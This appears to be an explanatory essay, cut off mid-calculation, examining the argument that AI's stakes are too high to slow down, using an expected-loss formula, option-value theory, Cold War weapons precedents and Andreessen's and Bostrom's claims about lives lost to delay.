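# Arguments that the stakes are too high to slow down AI, and how they are used against safety constraints

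## What the argument claims and what it has to show

A recurring argument in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) is that the stakes are too high to slow down. People who make it oppose a rule meant to make AI safer, but they usually grant that the rule addresses a real danger. They argue that delay would do more harm, because it would put off cures and economic growth or let a competitor build the most capable systems first. Politicians and AI companies have used the argument against state laws, federal testing plans and the companies' own promises. Planners of Cold War weapons programmes used an older version.

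People use the argument against safety constraints, meaning any law, test, commitment or waiting period meant to lower the risk from an AI system. Overriding a constraint means dropping, weakening, postponing or ignoring it for the sake of something that supposedly matters more.

US President Donald Trump gave a short version of the argument on 21 May 2026, after calling off the signing of an executive order. The order would have set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to share new models with the government before release (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*, 2026). *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber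 Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) has a longer quotation in which he gives a further reason, that AI was "causing tremendous good" and bringing in jobs.

Those remarks combine two arguments. The upside argument holds that delay does too much harm because AI's benefits would come later. The rival argument holds that it does too much harm because a competing country or company would take the lead, measured in months of capability or in computing power. American politicians of both parties use the rival argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". They also quote the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it and opposes European-style regulation for that reason.

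Different facts would defeat each argument. A treaty under which every country slowed down together would answer the rival argument but not the upside argument, since patients would still wait longer for a cure. The upside argument gives no reason to care who develops advanced AI first, because a drug that a Chinese laboratory discovers also works on Americans. The two arguments conflict on some policies. For example, selling advanced chips to a competitor may speed up the world's research while shrinking the seller's lead.

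### The premises

High stakes alone don't justify overriding a constraint. A sound argument for doing so needs five premises: the stakes are high, the constraint causes delay, the delay changes the outcome, the constraint prevents less harm than the delay causes, and no less drastic measure would secure both safety and speed.

Few people in the debate dispute that the stakes are high. The blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends safety laws and still accepts that the more AI matters, the more it matters that free countries get it first. It disputes the claim that safety laws would delay the United States enough to lose the race. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic misuse and report what they find. The essay puts the cost of such testing at perhaps $25 million,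 compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a coming model. People at AI laboratories suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 percent of training costs, to include staff time and delay. The essay adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, so with 2 percent in added costs the country could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times.

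This estimate is rough and converts everything into money, but a mandatory 90-day wait can cause a 90-day delay even if the tests cost little. The essay itself acknowledges that much stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and that laws burdening every school or small business that uses AI may do more damage than laws aimed at a few developers. Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that good rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

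Even a real delay may change little. Abiri objects to the rival argument on the grounds that leads do not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson add that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to the follower. They acknowledge that the owner of an AI system good enough to improve itself might gain a permanent lead, which they consider the best case for the other side, but they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. A short delay is more likely to lose a small lead, but losing it matters less if the other side would have caught up anyway. The upside argument must separately show that delaying AI would delay its benefits. If clinical trials determine how soon a drug reaches patients, holding back a new model for a month may not delay the drug at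 all.

As for measures that sacrifice less safety, the blog essay cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a proposed relaxation of chip export limits would leave America adding about twice as much new computing power as China, instead of ten to thirty times as much. Someone whose main concern is the lead could protect far more of it by keeping the limits than by removing a safety test. This counts against overriding a safety constraint only if keeping the limits is politically possible, and chip companies lobby hard for the sales.

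### The comparison

The remaining premise, that the loss outweighs the harm prevented, is a comparison of expected losses. Overriding a constraint is justified when

**b × R + d × B > a × C**

The letters stand for the following:

- a: the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the constraint buys
- C: the loss in a catastrophe
- b: the rise in the rival's chance of winning
- R: the loss if the rival wins
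- d: the length of the delay
- B: the benefit lost per unit of delay

The right-hand side is the value of the constraint. On the left, b × R represents the rival argument and d × B represents the upside argument. In the table's first two cases, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, a rival's victory would do 40, and the delay would lose 0.3 units of benefit. The table then repeats both cases with every stake ten times as large.

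| Case | a × C | b × R | d × B | Total cost of the constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 points, b = 1 point | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Keep |
| a = 1 point, b = 5 points | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | Override |
| First case, all stakes × 10 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Keep |
| Second case, all stakes × 10 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 23 | Override |

Multiplying all the stakes by the same amount changes neither answer, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison, so high stakes alone do not favour speed. The result depends heavily on the probabilities. In the first case, dropping the constraint would make sense only if keeping it raised the rival's chance of winning by more than 4.25 percentage points. Changing one stake without the others can also change the result, so a person who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will override the constraint more often.

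People can easily go from believing that b is above zero to believing that it is enormous. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people thinking about AI risk habitually treat any pressure that exists as if it were unlimited. Arbel and Tokson similarly write that an American lead has value at the margin, but that this value does not excuse AI from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology receives.

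R also needs care. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump repeated the worry about China and said that winning would help address the risks of AI. This is a stronger argument about a rival than one based on markets or prestige. If the rival would be more careless, its victory would make catastrophe more likely, and R includes that added risk. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the rival would be more careless, and that a winner who gave up safety to get ahead would then use the lead to make AI safer.

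Economists have found conditions under which higher stakes favour slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology sector by sector while it learns whether the technology is dangerous. Some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology after a disaster, and the damage grows with the new technology's power. Beyond an early period, the faster the technology would make the economy grow, the more slowly society should adopt it. Greater power makes a disaster worse, while a short delay loses little of a benefit that keeps growing for a very long time. This result depends on the damage in a disaster exceeding the gains from the technology. If some sectors would still benefit on balance after a disaster, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

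The hardest variable to estimate is a. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Each step up to a stronger model adds danger, and so does every month that an existing model is in operation. Slowing down helps only if research during the extra time improves protection. Without more safety research, slowing down leaves the danger of each step unchanged and adds months of exposure, so a can be negative.

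In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory does safety work first and then follows its original development path about a year late. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, so a in the formula is 67 percentage points. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the monthly risk under its ceiling within the year's delay. Gan also leaves the rival out of the model and allows a delay of twelve months, about the time the forecasters think a competitor would need to catch up. Anyone who expects a competitor to catch up sooner has to include b.

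### Option value

The formula treats the decision as a single choice on present evidence, but often a decision-maker can wait and learn more. When one of the options is permanent, waiting has a value of its own, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about wild land, and *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) restates it in two steps.

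An owner can clear a forest for a mine today or decide next year. Clearing today earns 2 units this year. By next year the owner will know whether the forest is precious, in which case having the mine there loses 10 units, or ordinary, in which case the mine earns 8. The chance that it is precious is 40 percent, so the mine's expected value next year is 0.8, and clearing today is worth 2.8 in total. An owner who compared only "clear now" with "never clear" would therefore clear. Waiting gives up the first 2 units but lets the owner mine only if the forest is ordinary, which has an expected value of 60 percent of 8, or 4.8, so waiting is better than clearing today.

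Dasgupta's general condition, with next year's values undiscounted, is that clearing today makes sense only if this year's gain exceeds the probability of the bad news times the loss it would bring. Here that hurdle is 4, and the gain is 2. The hurdle is the option value of the forest. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, and a first-year gain of 5 would clear it. The example also changes completely if either of its two conditions fails:

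| Is clearing permanent? | Does the owner learn anything by next year? | Clear now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.8 | 4.8 | Wait |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 0.8 | Clear now |
| No | Yes | 6.8 | 4.8 | Clear now |

With AI, the permanent choice might be to build a system that nobody can later control or withdraw. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes restraint now as preserving the option to halt later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous. If a constraint preserves that option, the option's value belongs on the right-hand side of the comparison, alongside a × C, and the case for overriding the constraint has to be correspondingly stronger.

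OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states that there is nothing to gain by delay if delay cannot resolve our ignorance. Waiting therefore has no option value if nobody tests the model in the meantime.

A better objection is that people learn about AI mainly by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models how this affects the case for speed. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. The first period has an expected value of minus 0.2. If full use reveals any harm and users can then stop, the second period has an expected value of 0.7, so going ahead yields 0.5 overall. If users cannot stop, going ahead loses 0.2 in each period. Gans's case for speed is thus strongest for uses of AI that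 people can reverse. It is weaker for loss of control, where people may discover the harm only when the disaster happens. Even when adoption is permanent, Gans finds that a limited early rollout can sometimes be worthwhile because of what people learn from it.

Experience since 2023 gives Gans some support. An open letter that year asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. *Technology Speed Limits*, which favours restraint in general, judges that this call seems premature in hindsight, because further scaling did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from it.

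Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on controls, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. The equivalent for AI is a lead that is never regained, or a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that "irreversible" needs a definition, since time runs one way and every loss is in some sense irreversible. Option value depends on how much future choice each loss removes. Rivalry complicates this further, because a competitor may make the permanent choice while one waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which that threat removes the usual benefit of waiting.

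### Motives

Critics often say that people who use the argument believe it because it suits them. This is a charge of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants shapes how they weigh the evidence, often without their noticing. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the conclusion.

A bad motive does not make an argument false. Abiri holds that the case for dropping safety rules survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Even if Abiri is right, those motives do not change the rival's chance of winning. Nor is a safety organisation's argument false because its funding depends on public alarm. A motive is a reason to check someone's estimates of a and b more closely, particularly where outsiders cannot see the evidence behind them. Psychologists have tested how much such motives distort judgement.

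Grace's essay lists arguments against slowing AI separately from motives for disliking the idea. One motive is the hope that advanced AI will come soon enough to save one's own generation from death. That hope can distort a person's estimate of the danger, but it is also a legitimate part of B when stated openly as a benefit to people now alive.

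## Cold War weapons programmes: when the feared rival was real and when it was not

Anyone who argues that slowing down would let a rival get ahead is partly guessing, because competitors keep their work secret. Historians can now check some of the guesses American officials made in the nuclear age, using opened archives, satellite photographs and defectors' accounts. In three of the four cases with unusually good records, the United States sped up its weapons work because it feared a rival. In the fourth, it stopped while its rival continued.

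### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs. The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. This was still enough to justify starting research, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it outweighed the cost.

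Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian David Holloway explains that Germany essentially decided during the war not to go ahead. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what a bomb would need. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole German project. The American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

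The American Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to investigate Germany's atomic bomb programme. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that the programme was years behind the American one. The following April, the team dismantled an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

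Work in America continued, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, left in December 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb programme. Historians usually count him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

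On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Harry Truman. They wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared a German attack, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

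The war with Japan lasted until August 1945, which gave a reason to continue the Manhattan Project after the German danger had passed. But the project had been launched for a different reason, and no official review seems to have asked whether the work should go on once that reason was gone. People who accept the removal of a constraint because of a rival would do well to decide beforehand what evidence about the rival would bring it back.

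The American bomb also led the next rival, the Soviet Union, to speed up its own project. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the Soviet project was about as small as the German one. After Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. This is an example of a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe and lead it to respond in kind. The Soviet project had begun in 1942, but the American bomb gave Stalin a reason to put it ahead of rebuilding a ruined country.

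### A safety check during the race

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set the air on fire. Nitrogen nuclei might fuse and heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, worked out why this would not happen. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and the burning can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Bethe found that the losses were far larger than the gains. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up a fuller calculation, with assumptions that favoured ignition, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Their report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test, and they still thought further work desirable.

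Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the project, wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He considered the loss from catastrophe (C in the previous section's comparison) far greater than the loss from a rival's victory (R), even when the rival was Adolf Hitler.

The Manhattan Project's check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere needed only a few theorists and did not delay the bomb, so a race does not always force a choice between speed and safety. But it is a weak precedent for AI. The result was reassuring, so nobody had to give anything up, and we cannot know whether Compton's colleagues would have stopped if it had been worrying. Nobody outside the project could examine the calculation, either. In a different calculation, American weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of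 lithium in a hydrogen bomb would stay inert, and the 1954 Bravo test in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts had thought most likely. Some American scientists and officials then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, whose chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer.

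The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and none of the eight members present dissented. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected that a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones would have little use except killing civilians in enormous numbers. In the same report they asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons and criticised the current scale of production of bomb material, so they did not want restraint in general.

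Six members answered the argument that the Russians might build the weapon by writing that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build it first but argued that the United States would not lose much. If the Soviet Union used the weapon, the United States could strike back with its large stock of atomic bombs about as effectively as with a Super. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed that Truman invite all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect preparations that led to a test.

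The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb while the United States did not, since the weapon could frighten allies and embolden an enemy even if no one used it. Truman met his senior advisers on 31 January 1950. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on atomic policy, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and replied that in that case there was no choice. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman cited his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor and promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

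Truman was right that the Soviet Union was pursuing a hydrogen bomb. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who reconstructed the programme from Soviet archives in the 1990s, recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that a team of theorists started work in June 1946. The Soviet government ordered formal studies of a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, more than nineteen months before Truman's decision. In autumn 1948, Andrei Sakharov thought of the layered design that the Soviet Union would test in 1953.

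But the Soviet leaders were also reacting to the Americans. The order of June 1948 came after papers arrived from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Stalin's circle read them as a sign that the United States might be close to a major advance. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that within four days of Truman's directive, a Soviet committee met to discuss speeding up. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton bomb. The American Bravo test of March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed, and they found it that spring.

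American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued. It is harder to say what the United States would have lost by waiting. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, reviewed the American decision in "The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb" (*Scientific American*, 1975) and judged that the advisers who had opposed developing the bomb were basically correct.

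The United States set off its first full hydrogen explosion in November 1952, two years and nine months after Truman's decision. The first Soviet test with a large fusion component came in August 1953. Had the Americans waited for that test and then worked at the same pace, they would have succeeded in about May 1956. By this rough estimate, the Soviet Union, which first tested the efficient two-stage design in November 1955, would have been ahead by six months. During those months the United States would still have had a much larger atomic arsenal, including fission bombs of several hundred kilotons. Soviet scientists might also have taken longer without American tests to react to.

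Truman could not have known any of this. Intelligence had expected the Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came, and his advisers had also underestimated the Russians, doubting that they would have a Super within a decade. Starting serious research was reasonable. The failure to try the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested is harder to defend, since a Soviet test would have given warning and the research could have continued in the meantime. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, urged the government to postpone its first hydrogen test and seek an agreement banning such tests, but it refused. That year the acting defence secretary wrote, in a memorandum since published in the State Department's records, that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians developed a usable stock of such weapons first.

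### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) reported that Soviet missile work had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. It used 500 missiles as its benchmark for a substantial force and called the figure arbitrary. In August 1958, forecasters estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles probably by 1962 and possibly by 1961, according to a CIA history of the estimates (1959).

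By August 1960 the forecasters disagreed widely. In that month's estimate, now public as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs. They could not positively identify any launch site apart from the test range. They relied partly on reasoning about what Soviet planners would want and how Soviet factories usually worked. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

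American satellites began returning photographs that month. By September 1961 the analysts had enough new evidence to cut their figure sharply in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares their new numbers with the previous year's forecasts, which come from the August estimate and a May 1961 memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

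| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (at time of writing) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was high, because the upper figure allowed for undiscovered sites. The first-generation force turned out to be four launchers at one complex, plus the pads at the test range. The analysts now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Earlier forecasters had assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could.

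The Soviet missile threat was exaggerated, but part of it was real. In 1961, American analysts confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union also built ICBMs, but later than feared. A subsequent American estimate in the State Department records gives 205 to 235 ICBM launchers for mid-1964, about what the Army and Navy had predicted for mid-1963.

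Several parties gained from the high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force ran the American ICBM programme, and a large Soviet force would justify a large American one. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, quotes the Air Force intelligence chief's November 1959 forecast of 800 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, and connects it to pressure for a larger budget. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because his boasts about missiles hid how few he had.

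The Army and Navy also had a motive, since they competed with the Air Force for money and benefited from low Soviet numbers. Their numbers came closest to the truth. An outsider could not have told which forecast to believe from each service's interests, and the absence of launch sites was better evidence. Many Air Force analysts probably believed their own figures, because they still estimated 50 launchers in a top-secret document after the photographs had come in.

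The missile gap dispute was about spending, and President Dwight Eisenhower's limits on missile programmes were not a safety constraint in the sense used for AI. Overriding them still had harmful consequences. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and historians often count the American missile advantage among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

In foreign policy writing, threat inflation means presenting a rival as stronger or closer than the evidence supports. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the idea of an AI cold war, along with major policy documents. Some of the critics it covers liken fears of Chinese AI to the earlier fears of a "bomber gap" and then a missile gap. Some of these critics suspect technology companies of using the fear to avoid regulation, while others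 accept that part of it is sincere.

Threat inflation recurs, but American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. It expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that official forecasts had underestimated the Soviet ICBM buildup through much of the 1960s. This history is a reason to examine the evidence behind each forecast, rather than to cut every estimate of a rival's strength by a standard amount.

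### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. Officials and outside scientists had argued that germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, that nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make cheap weapons that could kill many people.

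In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. It then enlarged its own programme. An organisation called Biopreparat hid military work inside a civilian drug and vaccine industry, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

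Opponents of restraint fear this outcome, in which the Soviet Union signed the treaty, cheated, and developed biological weapons without American competition for about twenty years. Yet it is hard to find anything the Soviet Union gained. Its leaders could not use a secret arsenal to intimidate anyone, and American nuclear weapons gave them strong reasons not to use it in war. The United States lost the ability to retaliate with biological weapons, which its own planners had valued very little.

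The real danger was that, in a war, Americans might have faced diseases for which they had too few vaccines and too little warning. A new American germ arsenal would have done almost nothing about that. Better vaccines, disease surveillance and intelligence would have helped, and Nixon's policy allowed all of them. The strongest objection to the American approach is that the government gave these defences too little attention after signing the treaty.

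American restraint also failed to reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he toured their former sites in late 1991. A country that stops its programme without letting its rival verify that it has stopped may put itself at a disadvantage and get little restraint in return.

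### How far the comparison reaches

Writers draw different lessons for AI from this period. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and concludes that the superpowers need AI arms control. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays that question whether "arms race" describes AI at all.

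The case for speed is stronger for AI than for these weapons in one respect. The General Advisory Committee could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen non-military uses, so delaying it would not hold back benefits such as medical cures. AI has many non-military uses, and the argument that delay would postpone their benefits, which hardly arose in these four cases, has to be weighed separately.

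Deterrence may also work differently with AI. Atomic bombs could deter an attack with a hydrogen bomb, and nuclear weapons could deter one with anthrax, so the United States could safely come second or not compete at all. Nobody knows whether the second-best AI would protect its owner in the same way. If a lead in AI compounds, losing the race could be worse than it would have been in 1950. Anyone who cites Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons as an argument for pacing (deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible) has to explain what would deter rivals as the nuclear arsenal did.

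Other differences between nuclear weapons and AI favour caution. A bomb does its main harm when someone decides to use it, and the threat of retaliation can influence that decision. Loss of control over an AI system would require no such decision, and it could harm the country in the lead. The closest nuclear parallel is the question of whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because that danger would have come from a bomb that worked.

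Checking on a rival is probably harder with AI than it was with missiles. ICBM launchers were large and stayed in place, so satellite photographs settled the argument over Soviet missile numbers in about a year. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, but the images do not show what the computers inside are training. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme that looked like a drug industry, may be a better guide than missiles to what a government could hide.

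Four cases also cannot show how often a feared rival turns out to be real. These four are well documented, and it was partly luck that none ended in nuclear war.

| Episode | Claim | What was true | Was the decision reasonable on what people knew then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Germany might build it first | Germany had a small project that never came close | Yes at the start; from late 1944 it needed a different justification |
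| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union would build one anyway | Soviet scientists were already at work, and American progress spurred them on | Yes for research; doubtful for not first seeking a mutual ban |
| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | It had at most 10–25 launchers in September 1961 | Some insurance made sense in 1958; by 1960 the missing launch sites counted against the high forecasts |
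| Biological weapons | The United States could safely stop alone | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale and gained little | Yes, because nuclear weapons deterred attack, though defences needed more attention |

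## The claim that delaying AI costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, argues against slowing AI partly because it might lead to medical cures. In June 2023 he published a long essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", in which, according to Fortune (2023), he expected AI to improve everything from medicine to the arts. In October he followed it with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media quotes its main claim about slowing AI: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen added that when people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it could have averted are "a form of murder".

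This claim is partly right. About 170,000 people die every day. If a future AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-month delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths. These deaths are as real as deaths in an accident, though they are easy to ignore because nobody can name the victims.

Calling delay "murder" claims more than that delay costs lives. Murder requires an intent to kill, and a legislator who requires a safety test intends to prevent deaths. By Andreessen's standard, a company that released an AI too early and killed people by accident would also be guilty of murder. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, and questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. But a pause on the largest general models, such as the one that an open letter requested in 2023, would also delay whatever those models could do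 for medicine.

Andreessen also argues that AI won't destroy the world, a theme of the podcast episode *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). Someone who thinks the danger is about zero will reject any delay meant to reduce it, regardless of how many lives AI might save. The argument is more interesting if it still works when the danger is large. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent two decades warning about human extinction, set out to show that it can.

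### From future generations to people now alive

Bostrom's earlier work supports the opposite conclusion, although "Astronomical Waste", his 2003 paper in *Utilitas*, seems at first to argue for haste. Stars are burning energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use to support life. One of his more cautious estimates is that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies means the loss of more than ten trillion potential human lives.

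Bostrom then reverses the conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would lose the whole future rather than a small part of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

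This calculation gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Near the end of the same paper, Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people. If advanced technology could greatly extend those people's lives, someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of them dying in a catastrophe against the risk of them dying of old age before the technology arrived. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view should care much more about speed.

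In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that second case in detail for people alive today. Like Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to speed up medicine enormously, and he thinks it could reverse ageing. His view of the danger has changed much less than his choice of whom to count. He now leaves out future generations, who accounted for nearly all the value that made a delay of 10 million years worthwhile.

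Critics objected that this choice settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it deserved study because it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is true of most public spending, but caring less about future people is different from not caring whether any exist, and governments do plan for later generations when they store nuclear waste or limit climate change.

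When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also wrote that he might never do the matching analysis he had planned, which would count future people.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

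His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Young adults in rich countries have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

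Let x be the chance of failure. Launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better when

**x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent**

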